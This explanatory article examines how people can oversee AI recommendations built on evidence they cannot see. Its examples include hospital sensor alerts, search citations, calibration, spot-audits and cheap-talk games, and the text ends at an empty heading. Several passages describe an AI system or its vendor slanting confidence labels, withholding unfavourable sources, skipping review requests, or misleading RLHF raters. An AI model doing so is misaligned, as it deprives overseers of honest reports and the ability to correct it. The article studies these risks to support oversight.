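# Evaluating AI recommendations that rely on information the human overseer cannot access

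## Overseeing advice without seeing its evidence

AI systems now give people advice based on data those people do not see. A hospital monitor alerts a nurse to a patient, and a search assistant answers a question from web pages the reader never opens. Someone still has to accept, reject or grade the advice, but they can't check it in the usual way, by looking at the evidence behind it. Hospitals, software companies and AI safety researchers all face the question of what that person can still establish and which aids help.

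In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, introduced a sensor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. The device, a small silicone hexagon worn on the chest, continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and software turns the readings into alerts. Schellmann (2026) reports in *AI enters the exam room*, an article for Scientific American, that Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, found the alerts vague. They flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and Beebe often followed up on them and found nothing wrong.

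Beebe is the overseer in this case, the person who must accept, reject or grade an AI recommendation. The alert is the recommendation, and it amounts to little more than "go and look at this patient". The readings that triggered it are hidden evidence, meaning data that a recommendation is based on but that the overseer cannot see when judging it.

The words "when judging it" matter because one person can have access to readings that another can't see. KFF Health News' *Forget Ringing the Button for the Nurse* (2024) describes the control room at Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital that uses the same sensor. When a patient's readings drift outside the normal range, a red checkmark appears beside the patient's name. A technician can then open the record, see the vital signs over time, and decide whether to contact the nurses on the floor. A floor nurse who takes the call gets the technician's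 conclusion and whatever evidence the technician passes on.

### Why the evidence stays hidden

Sensor data often arrive too fast for people to follow, or in a form they cannot read. BioButton records more than 1,000 measurements a day per patient. On the morning KFF Health News visited, one technician in Houston was watching 446 patients, which at that rate means about five new measurements every second. The Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program, predicts dangerously low blood pressure during surgery using 23 features of the arterial pressure waveform, according to *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an article on the product. An anaesthetist can see that waveform on a screen but cannot read the 23 features by eye. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a similar example from robotics, in which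 a warehouse operator cannot read a robot's sensor stream.

Privacy is a different obstacle, because the overseer may be able to read the data but not be allowed to. Apple faces this with its email summaries, since it has undertaken not to collect or read users' messages. In 2025 it described a workaround in which a language model first writes a large set of invented emails on many topics. Apple converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends these to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in. Each device compares them with a sample of its own recent emails and reports which invented email is closest. A technique called differential privacy adds random noise to the reports, so that Apple learns which invented emails are the most common matches overall but not which one any particular device reported. Apple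 can then test its summaries on the most common matches. These tests may be a good guide to average quality, but Apple's engineers still cannot check whether the summary of a particular real email left out something important.

The evidence can also stay hidden because the system never showed what it fetched. A language model by itself answers from patterns it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first fetches documents for the question, such as web pages or company files, and the model then writes an answer from them. Microsoft says that with its web search tool, the model retrieves current information from the public web and grounds its response in it before generating any output. The reader sees the answer, usually with some links. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, inline citations show only the most relevant references, and the complete list of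 addresses the model consulted, which is often longer, is in a separate field that a developer has to request. The gap between sources cited and sources consulted can grow with a deep research agent, which runs many searches by itself and writes a report with citations.

Some of these causes are easier to fix than others. A company could list every page its model fetched if it designed its product to do so. A better interface will not let an engineer read private email while the promise to keep it private stands. Sensor readings fall in between, because a hospital can show a nurse all of them, but the nurse will still not have time to go through them.

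### Gaps of other kinds

AI safety researchers more often discuss a gap in skill than a gap in access to evidence. They call this problem scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define as the problem of supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Such an overseer may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, designed experiments that separate the two gaps. In some tasks, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about an article that only the AI advisers can read. In others, including mathematics problems, the judge and advisers work from the same text, so any remaining gap is one of ability. Carro and colleagues gave the advisers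 no privileged access and instead chose stronger models as advisers than as judges.

A rough test is whether the overseer could evaluate the advice if given the data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes this distinction using the economic term "principal", meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts. Standard accounts treat unequal information as a disclosure problem, in which the principal could understand the agent's actions once the agent shared the relevant facts. More disclosure will not solve the problem if the principal receives the facts but cannot process them.

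The test does not always separate hidden evidence from a gap in skill. An anaesthetist who received the 23 waveform features as a table of numbers would have the data but learn little from it, so sensor cases can involve both. Most of them still count as hidden evidence because the obstacle is time and format. An engineer with an afternoon and the right software could check the same readings.

Hidden evidence is also easy to confuse with a hidden algorithm. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020) describes Sepsis Watch, software at Duke University Hospital that scans patients' charts and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Dina Sarro, a nurse who passed the warnings on to doctors, had no good answer when they asked why the software had picked out a patient, because nobody could trace how the algorithm had reached its result. But the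 nurses could read the charts, and they began reviewing a patient's chart before phoning the doctor so that they could defend the warning. This is a cross-check, which means looking at the raw data behind one recommendation before acting on it. A cross-check can work even when nobody understands the algorithm, but hidden evidence makes it slow or impossible.

Schellmann's article also describes the reverse gap, where the human knows something the AI does not. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged a newly arrived woman for sepsis. The protocol called for intravenous fluids at once, but Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. He refused the charge nurse's order to give it, and a doctor stepped in and prescribed a drug that raised her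 blood pressure without adding fluid.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the reverse gap simply. A model predicts an outcome Y from features X. Other features, Z, also influence Y, and the model lacks them but the human sometimes has them. At child welfare hotlines, for example, the model has large amounts of administrative data, while the call worker has heard the caller. In earlier interviews, these workers were unsure which information the model had and which it lacked.

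*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the human and the AI as each holding part of a common pool of information. Most real overseers likewise have some information the system lacks and lack some that it has. If a recommendation looks wrong to a clinician at the bedside, the system may have picked up a danger the clinician can't see, or it may have missed something the clinician can. These cases call for opposite responses, but the clinician has trouble telling them apart without knowing which data the system used.

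### Deciding, grading and training

An overseer may have to decide a single case immediately. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, starts from the natural standard that users should accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. But an overseer can't apply this standard when deciding without the evidence that would show the output to be correct. The review also describes an alternative from Fok and Weld, which judges the user's strategy by the AI's expected correctness. In their example, a person has historically been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly, even if this is the rare case where the AI is wrong. This is about the best an overseer can aim for when the evidence is hidden, and it makes it more important to know the AI's track record.

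Establishing that record means grading a system over many cases, which is a separate task and often falls to a different person. The hospital that buys a monitor has to judge all its alerts. One figure it needs is the predictive value, the share of the alarms or recommendations issued that are right. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California whom Schellmann interviewed, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, which would be a predictive value of about 50%. UC Davis had to make such a judgement about BioButton, and after a pilot of about a year it decided against the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over the existing monitors. A grader can wait for outcomes, many of which become known later, but not all do. If a nurse treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the grader can't tell from the record whether the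 alert was false or the treatment worked.

In the remaining task, the overseer's ratings train the system. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a simple version, people pick the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Software learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate a new answer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that earlier theoretical analyses of RLHF assumed raters who see everything. ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web content that the model has read, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that feedback. Unlike a mistaken decision about one patient, a mistake that raters share can affect many people, because it becomes part of what the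 model learns to aim for.

### Four devices

When an overseer cannot fully cross-check a recommendation, designers and regulators can provide several substitutes for the evidence. Each depends on conditions that the overseer usually cannot confirm alone.

A provenance display shows where the data came from, when, and what the system did to them, with or without showing the data themselves. For a chest-sensor alert, it might give the vital sign that changed, the period the readings cover, and how many readings the software discarded as faulty. Schellmann's article similarly argues that tools should identify the signals that triggered an alert and not just present a score. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) discusses a related idea for recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for people. It uses the term "source transparency" for making clear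 why and where a recommendation originates. OpenAI's full list of consulted web addresses is also a provenance display, since it gives the origin of the material without its text. Because the data can stay hidden, a provenance display can be used even with private records. It helps only if the account of origins is complete and true and the overseer can draw a conclusion from it. An experienced nurse can learn something from "Heart rate, last 30 minutes", but a reader may learn very little from a list of 60 web addresses.

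A citation requirement makes each factual claim point to a source that can be opened, so that the overseer can, in principle, check the claim against it. OpenAI requires developers who display its web results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. Its formatting advice says that a citable unit should keep the same label across runs, be easy for a person to inspect, and be large enough to make sense but small enough to stay precise. It recommends citing blocks of text for most systems, because a pointer to a whole document leaves the reader searching and exact line numbers are harder for the model. Citations help only if the overseer can access the source and opens it, and if the source supports the claim, a property called citation correctness. A further condition, citation faithfulness, is that the model used the source to reach the claim rather than attaching it afterwards.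 A reader can test correctness by opening the link, but faithfulness is much harder to judge from outside. It matters most to someone who wants to know what the answer is based on.

In a spot-audit, someone with access to the evidence fully checks a randomly chosen share of recommendations against it. This gives the overseer an estimated error rate, but no new information about any particular unaudited case. If auditors check 50 of a week's 1,000 recommendations and find 5 wrong, then about one in ten of the rest is probably wrong too. Because the auditor and the overseer can be different people, a hospital can let a few authorised staff open private records on behalf of everyone else. The method works only if the selection is random, the auditors can tell right from wrong once they see the evidence, and the system doesn't behave differently on the cases they pick. Expecting an audit may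 also improve the conduct of whoever is being audited, which is a separate benefit from measuring it.

Calibrated confidence attaches a probability to each recommendation so that, for example, 70% of the recommendations given a 70% probability turn out to be right. Passi and colleagues also list coloured highlights and hedging phrases as ways to convey uncertainty, but only numbers can be checked exactly against this standard. The overseer can use the number without seeing the underlying data, so this approach suits all three causes of hidden evidence. But the overseer has to trust that someone has compared earlier probabilities with what actually happened in similar cases, because a monitor calibrated on one hospital's patients may be badly off on another's. Calibration also describes groups of cases rather than individual ones, so a nurse who reads "70%" beside a patient's name learns how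 often such alerts are right, but still has to find out whether this one is.

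## What an overseer can infer from a recommendation alone

### The ceiling on blind review

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is right 80% of the time, and the overseer knows this figure but has no other clue about the case at hand. An overseer who accepts all of 1,000 recommendations makes the right call 800 times. An overseer who tries to exercise some judgement by rejecting a random fifth of them rejects about 160 good recommendations and 40 bad ones. This overseer makes the right call about 680 times, accepting 640 good recommendations and rejecting 40 bad ones. Rejecting at random catches a fifth of the errors but lowers the overseer's accuracy from 80% to 68%.

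If the advice is right with probability p and the overseer accepts a random share a of it, the share of correct decisions is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). This is linear in a, so the overseer does best by accepting everything if p is above one half and rejecting everything if p is below it. The highest accuracy possible in blind review is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes the same all-or-nothing policy as rational for operators who cannot cross-check an alarm, although when alarms are right 80% of the time, many operators instead follow about 80% of them.

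The p in this formula is a predictive value, and it can be much lower than a system's test results suggest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and an AI that flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, the AI flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the healthy. Only 6.5% of the flagged people have the disease, so an overseer who cares only about the number of correct calls should dismiss every flag.

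Most doctors would object that missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives the rule for errors that are not equally harmful. Let p be the probability that action is needed, W the harm from acting when one shouldn't, and M the harm from failing to act when one should. The average harm is (1 − p)W from acting and pM from not acting, so acting is better whenever p is above W/(W + M). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, as before. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold falls to 5%, and the doctor should follow up every flag even though more than nine in ten are false. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the doctor should ignore them all.

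Either way, the blind overseer is choosing one policy for all the recommendations, regardless of the patient. To do better, the overseer needs information that helps distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. Sometimes the overseer already has it, like the nurse who saw a dialysis catheter that the sepsis software had missed. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an assisted human can beat the algorithm acting alone because the human has such private information. McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions. The best-performing algorithm was designed for people who would follow it selectively, when they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than unassisted participants and better than the best algorithm did by itself.

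### What an interested adviser can convey

An overseer with no private information has to rely on the adviser for clues about whether the advice is right. Advice often comes with labels such as "urgent" or "high confidence", which would help if they correlated with whether the advice was right. Economists study this as a game between a sender, who knows the facts, and a receiver, who hears the sender's message and then acts. They call the messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them. The analysis applies even to an AI system with no desires of its own, as long as someone, such as a vendor, has tuned its messages towards a goal.

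An overseer can believe an AI's honest message if the two want the same thing in every case, but no message helps if the AI wants its recommendation accepted every time. If the phrase "high confidence" made acceptance more likely, the AI would attach it to every recommendation, good or bad, and the phrase would stop carrying information. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 4*, lists this case among the games in which every equilibrium is uninformative. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

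Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests partly agree. The sender's message then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (The published proof contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

A small example shows why an overseer can trust a range when it can't trust an exact figure. A monitor measures how ill a patient is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The nurse wants to respond with an urgency equal to the illness, but the vendor, which fears blame for missed cases, wants the urgency to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual urgency and its ideal. The nurse can't take an exact score at face value, because the vendor would then have the monitor report 0.6 for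 a patient at 0.5. The nurse can trust the monitor if it reports only "mild" for 0 to 0.3 and "serious" for 0.3 to 1. The nurse then responds to each word at the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a patient exactly at the boundary, the vendor's ideal urgency is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. The vendor prefers the response to "mild" below the boundary and the response to "serious" above it, so it has no reason to misuse either word.

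The vocabulary can be finer when the two sides' ideals are closer. Wolitzky's formula for this case implies that three words require a gap below 1/12, and that no informative message is possible at a gap of 1/4 or more. With these preferences, both the vendor and the overseer are better off when the messages carry more detail. Unless someone has compared past scores with outcomes, a risk score given to two decimal places may give the overseer no more information than a coarse label.

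A system's comparison of two options can be believable even when its endorsement of one is not. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants to sell either one. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer, and the two values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer also has an outside option whose value is drawn in the same way. Without any message, the buyer expects a good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller names the better good, its expected value rises to 2/3 and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. An overseer might similarly ask a system which of two recommendations has more support, since the system may have less reason to answer that question misleadingly. The result is fragile because if the seller earned slightly more on one good, that difference would determine which good the seller named. Wolitzky raises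 a similar doubt about whether equilibria of this kind are robust.

### Evidence an adviser can withhold but not forge

Unlike a reassurance, a source that the overseer can open is hard to fake, although the adviser can still leave it out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such verifiable disclosure to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Their central result is that an adviser in this position may end up revealing everything, which economists call unravelling.

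Suppose every vendor has an audit that grades its system from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and wants buyers to believe its grade is high. If no vendor published, buyers would assume the average, 3. Vendors with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent vendors are those with grades from 1 to 3, and buyers lower their guess to 2. Now the vendors with a 3 publish, the guess drops to 1.5, and the vendors with a 2 publish too. Only the vendors with a 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer a silent vendor's grade.

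The argument depends on buyers knowing that each vendor has an audit. Suppose instead that half of the vendors never had one, and that buyers can't tell which. The systems of these unaudited vendors still average a grade of 3. If vendors with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, buyers should expect a silent vendor's system to average about 2.57. A vendor with a 3 still does better by publishing, but vendors with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent. Buyers now rate a system with a 1 more than a grade and a half too high. Their reasoning is still sound, because five in seven of the silent vendors have no audit to withhold and buyers can't identify the other two.

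Overseers of AI systems often do not know what evidence the system had. If an answer cites no contrary source, the search may have found none, or it may have found several that the model left out. A complete list of the documents consulted would let the reader distinguish the two cases, even without the documents' text, because the reader would know what evidence there was to disclose. A list that the vendor can edit would not help, since the vendor could remove documents from it.

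Unravelling also requires people to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a simple laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

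The game is much simpler than a hospital ward or a search page, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The effect is still a concern because feedback made the laboratory receivers more sceptical, and a reader who never opens the sources behind an answer may never get that feedback, since they don't find out which omissions mattered. A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Even that training has a limit when an overseer can't tell whether evidence exists, because silence could mean either that there was nothing to disclose or that something was withheld.

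### A request for review as a signal

Even an adviser that shares the overseer's goals can fail to get a warning across. Tong shows this with a game about a warehouse robot. The robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its depth cameras and force sensors show whether the rack is sound or a bracket is about to give way, but the human operator can't read those sensors and knows only that the chance of a hazard is 30%. The possible outcomes, with their values to the operator, are these:

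| Outcome | Value | Chance if the rack is sound | Chance if the bracket is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |

On average, the grab is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if the bracket is failing. The operator puts the chance that the rack is sound at 70%, so the expected value of the grab is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49. She lets the robot proceed, which is the best decision she can make without the information she cannot access. Comparing the losses gives the same answer. A bad grab loses 840 and a needless halt forgoes 430, so she should accept if the chance that the rack is sound exceeds 840/1,270, or about 66%.

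The robot can also ask for review before it acts, at a cost of 100. In Tong's model, the operator can stop a grab only if the robot asks. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate stays at 30% and she approves the grab. The robot expects this and gains nothing by asking, so it doesn't. When the bracket is failing, the grab therefore goes ahead, even though the robot knows about the failure and a halt would prevent the accident.

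If both sides instead understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, a request raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab. The robot considers her equally likely to want a hazardous grab stopped or to want it to go ahead. Asking in the hazardous case therefore avoids a loss of 840 half of the time and loses 100 every time, for an expected net gain of 320. A hazard arises 30% of the time, so the gain over never asking is 0.30 × 320 = 96. The gain is larger for an operator who does want hazardous grabs stopped. Her expected value rises from 49 to 271, because she keeps the 301 from sound racks and loses only an expected 30 from being asked about the others.

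The result assumes shared goals. The robot and operator receive the same reward in Tong's game, so the robot has no reason to hide a hazard or invent one. A robot tuned to maximise picks per hour would have a reason not to ask, and the operator could then infer little from its silence. Cheap-talk theory helps explain why shared goals aren't sufficient. Players with identical interests can communicate honestly, but they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to send an informative one. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or scarce enough to be informative. If a system asks for approval at every step, its requests don't distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones.

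Repetition can get the robot and the operator out of the trap. If the same hidden fault persists, the operator can identify it from the first accident, because 90% of hazardous grabs end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, and neither happens when the rack is sound. The robot can also ask even when it expects her to approve the current grab, so that she will know better next time. Either way, at least one hazardous grab goes ahead. Tong proves these results for a simplified setting, in which one round's action doesn't change the physical state of the next, and leaves the best long-run policy open. Nobody has yet shown that human operators treat such requests as the model's credible case requires.

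### Counting the same evidence twice

An overseer who has some information of their own still has to combine it with the recommendation, which is difficult when the AI's evidence is hidden. In the rare-disease example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the doctor and the AI each catch 70% of cases and have a 1% false alarm rate. A flag from either alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI reanalysed what the doctor had already seen and reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who can't see what the AI used doesn't know which figure applies.

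People tend to assume something close to the higher figure. This mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. It is easy to make because the person sees two conclusions that agree, and agreement between independent sources is strong support. To correct for the overlap, the person would have to know what went into the recommendation, which the recommendation alone doesn't show.

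In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a human and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging a set of equally reliable clues, some of which they share. The human knows how precise each estimate is but treats the two as independent, and so gives the shared clues too much weight. If the human already has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI improves the human's estimates. If the human has more than half, the AI makes them worse unless its precision exceeds a certain threshold.

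A human who neglects the overlap can lose more from the AI's advice than an ideal reasoner would gain from it. Suppose the human's clues are as informative as the background knowledge that everyone starts with, the AI is half as precise as the human, and the overlap is 80%. The human alone has an expected squared error of 0.500. An ideal reasoner who knew the overlap could use the AI's estimate to reduce this to about 0.493, because the estimate contains a little new information. A human who neglects the overlap ends up at 0.528, which is worse than if they had not seen the estimate.

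A better AI doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If it draws more clues from the same pool, the proportion that the human already has stays roughly constant. With the 80% overlap in this example, the assisted human never beats both the human alone and the AI alone, however precise the AI becomes. New sensors would reduce the overlap because they add clues that the human lacks. A recommendation based on readings the nurse has never seen is therefore worth more as a second opinion, but to benefit, the nurse has to know that it is based on such readings. A provenance display could show this.

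Correlation neglect is an error of reasoning, and training might reduce it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) describes a difficulty that even an overseer who reasons perfectly would face. She can easily compare the AI's predictions with her own, but doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. She wants a rule for using them that does at least as well as ignoring the AI under every possibility she considers plausible, and better under some.

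Such a rule exists if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the overseer's. When the AI overestimates in the cases she underestimates, their mistakes partly cancel. If their errors do tend to coincide, the covariance between them (how far they vary together) must be smaller than the AI's lowest plausible covariance with the truth, multiplied by the share of the variance in her judgements that is due to error. If that share is a quarter, the covariance between their errors must be less than a quarter of the AI's lowest plausible covariance with the truth. The share is smaller for a more accurate overseer, so she can tolerate less shared error.

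Byun and Wilder then compared the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, with those of human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.216. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to look for what others had missed or to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, a contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, made the correlation negative, and it slightly improved the combined predictions.

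The ForecastBench figure may exaggerate the problem. When a question resolves as yes or no, both forecasts are compared with the same 0 or 1, so two cautious forecasters will miss in the same direction even if they are otherwise unalike. There may also be less reason to expect shared errors when only the AI has access to a sensor feed, which was not the case in the forecasting tasks. In both settings, though, the overseer can't infer from the AI's good average score whether its mistakes will coincide with hers. She can find out only by comparing her judgments and the AI's with outcomes.

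### Questioning an adviser as an interactive proof

All of these approaches take the recommendation as given. An overseer may also be able to ask questions, and a language model will usually answer them at length. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) set out when the answers justify accepting a claim. They adapt the interactive proof from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited resources. Their prover is a language model, and their verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

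The running example is a conference schedule that a model presents as free of conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for instance that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after a preset number of passes. An unchecked explanation, however convincing, doesn't count towards acceptance and can only help her decide where to look next.

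The guarantee depends on two numbers for each round. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest chance that a false claim survives the check when the person carries it out correctly. The execution bound, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim passes the round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and the bounds for successive rounds multiply. If a check catches half of false claims and the person performs it correctly 90% of the time, a false claim passes one round at most 55% of the time and five rounds at most about 5% of the time. These bounds hold for any answers the model gives, including answers it adapts to earlier questions.

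The same human errors can also cause true claims to be rejected. With c at 90% and a model that always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 59% chance of surviving five rounds, because a single mistake can lead to its rejection. Adding rounds lowers that chance further. So the person must be very reliable on each small check, and someone must have good grounds for the value of c, including in cases where the model's answer is designed to confuse.

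The false-pass bound is also hard to meet. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, a random draw finds the fault one time in 20. The organiser would need 59 passes to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements once. The method does better when each check is likely to expose any error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Freivalds' check, a short randomised calculation that catches a wrong matrix product at least half of the time. Under their assumptions about human effort, five such checks keep false acceptance below 3.3% and accept true claims at least 91% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so the false-acceptance bound is 6.2%, above the 5% target. If the mental load of the full multiplication is halved, it meets the targets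 for both false and true acceptance as well. Zhang and colleagues tested the general approach only with language models in both roles, so their figures for human reliability remain assumptions.

The overseer in this scheme needs evidence, but she doesn't need to see the model's inner workings. She needs a complete list of what could be wrong, made before the model can influence it, and access to the original record for whichever item she draws, unless an exact external checker can replace that record. This is far less access than she would need to read everything. A hospital could grant it for a patient's sensor log, but Apple could not grant it for private email.

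## What confidence figures and spot-audits can establish in theory

### Calibration and what it leaves out

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives the standard formal definition of calibration. Let Y be 1 if an event occurs (for example, a patient needs treatment) and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(Z) be the probability the system states for that event after processing its data Z. The system is perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(Z) = b) = b for every value b that it states, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. This can't be confirmed exactly from a finite number of cases, so the working version allows a small margin of error and a small share of exceptions.

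A system can meet this standard and still be useless for judging individual cases. Suppose 300 of a monitor's 1,000 alerts are genuine, and the monitor labels every one "30% likely to be genuine." It is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the alerts are genuine. But the nurse learns only the base rate, the overall frequency of genuine alerts, which doesn't help her decide which patient to visit first. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and she has no other information, she should dismiss every alert, and she will be right 700 times.

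A second monitor labels 250 of the alerts "90%" and the other 750 "10%". If 225 alerts in the first group and 75 in the second are genuine, this monitor is perfectly calibrated too. A nurse who acts on the first group and dismisses the second makes the right call on 900 of the 1,000 alerts. The second monitor has what statisticians call sharpness, which the first lacks. A hospital that tested only for calibration could not tell the two monitors apart.

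### Scoring confidence against outcomes

A scoring rule assigns a number to each stated probability based on what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gets a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed these rules into a general method for assessing forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

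The best-known rule penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a forecaster believes an alert has a 70% chance of being genuine, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 90% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Training a system with the plain distance would therefore teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

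Proper scores also reward sharpness, as Gneiting notes in a set of slides. Both monitors are perfectly calibrated, but the one that always states 30% has an average squared penalty of 0.21, while the one that states 90% or 10% averages 0.09.

Confidence figures can't be scored until someone knows the outcomes, which are often easier to obtain than the evidence. For example, a nurse can't follow a sensor stream, but the hospital will usually find out whether the patient got worse. But no later event settles a search assistant's claim about a company's accounts, so someone has to check the accounts. In cases like this, spot-audits supply the outcomes needed to test calibration.

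### When calibrated confidence misleads a rational overseer

If the nurse also has information of her own, even perfect calibration may not let her find the best policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez model a person who forms her own level of confidence that action is needed, then sees the system's probability, then decides. They call her rational if her policy is monotone, meaning that she never becomes less willing to act when neither her own confidence nor the system's falls. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk, yet every monotone policy is worse than the best policy available.

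Their proof contains a small example, which becomes concrete with a nurse, a monitor and some numbers. The nurse's own worry about a patient is low, medium or high, and the monitor states 40%, 50% or 80%. Only six combinations occur, each for a sixth of the patients. The cells give the share of patients who need treatment:

| Nurse's own worry | Monitor states 40% | Monitor states 50% | Monitor states 80% |
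|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | none | none |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | none |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The monitor is perfectly calibrated, since the columns average 40%, 50% and 80%. The nurse's worry is also informative, since the rows average 20%, 50% and 60%. If the two errors are equally bad, the best policy is to treat only the patients in the three cells marked 80%, which is right 80% of the time. But when the monitor shows 50%, this policy requires the nurse to treat the patients who worry her moderately and leave the ones who worry her most, which no monotone policy does. The best monotone policy treats all four groups on the right-hand side of the table's staircase (medium worry at 50%, and every patient of high worry). It is right 70% of the time, compared with the 60% that either the nurse or the monitor could reach alone.

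The monitor's figure of 50% is an average over patients whom the nurse can tell apart and the monitor can't, so it is correct for the whole group but wrong for each half. Better modelling of the monitor's own data would not necessarily help, because the proof also covers a system that states the true probability given everything in its data. The person's private information can still divide those cases into groups with different probabilities.

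The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for them in existing data from 471 American participants, who made 15,063 predictions with AI help. The four tasks were dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. Reversals like the one in the table were rarest in the city task, the only task where people with AI help did better than the AI alone. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody in this dataset did the same task with and without the reversals. A later card-game experiment varied the reversals directly.

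### Alignment between two kinds of confidence

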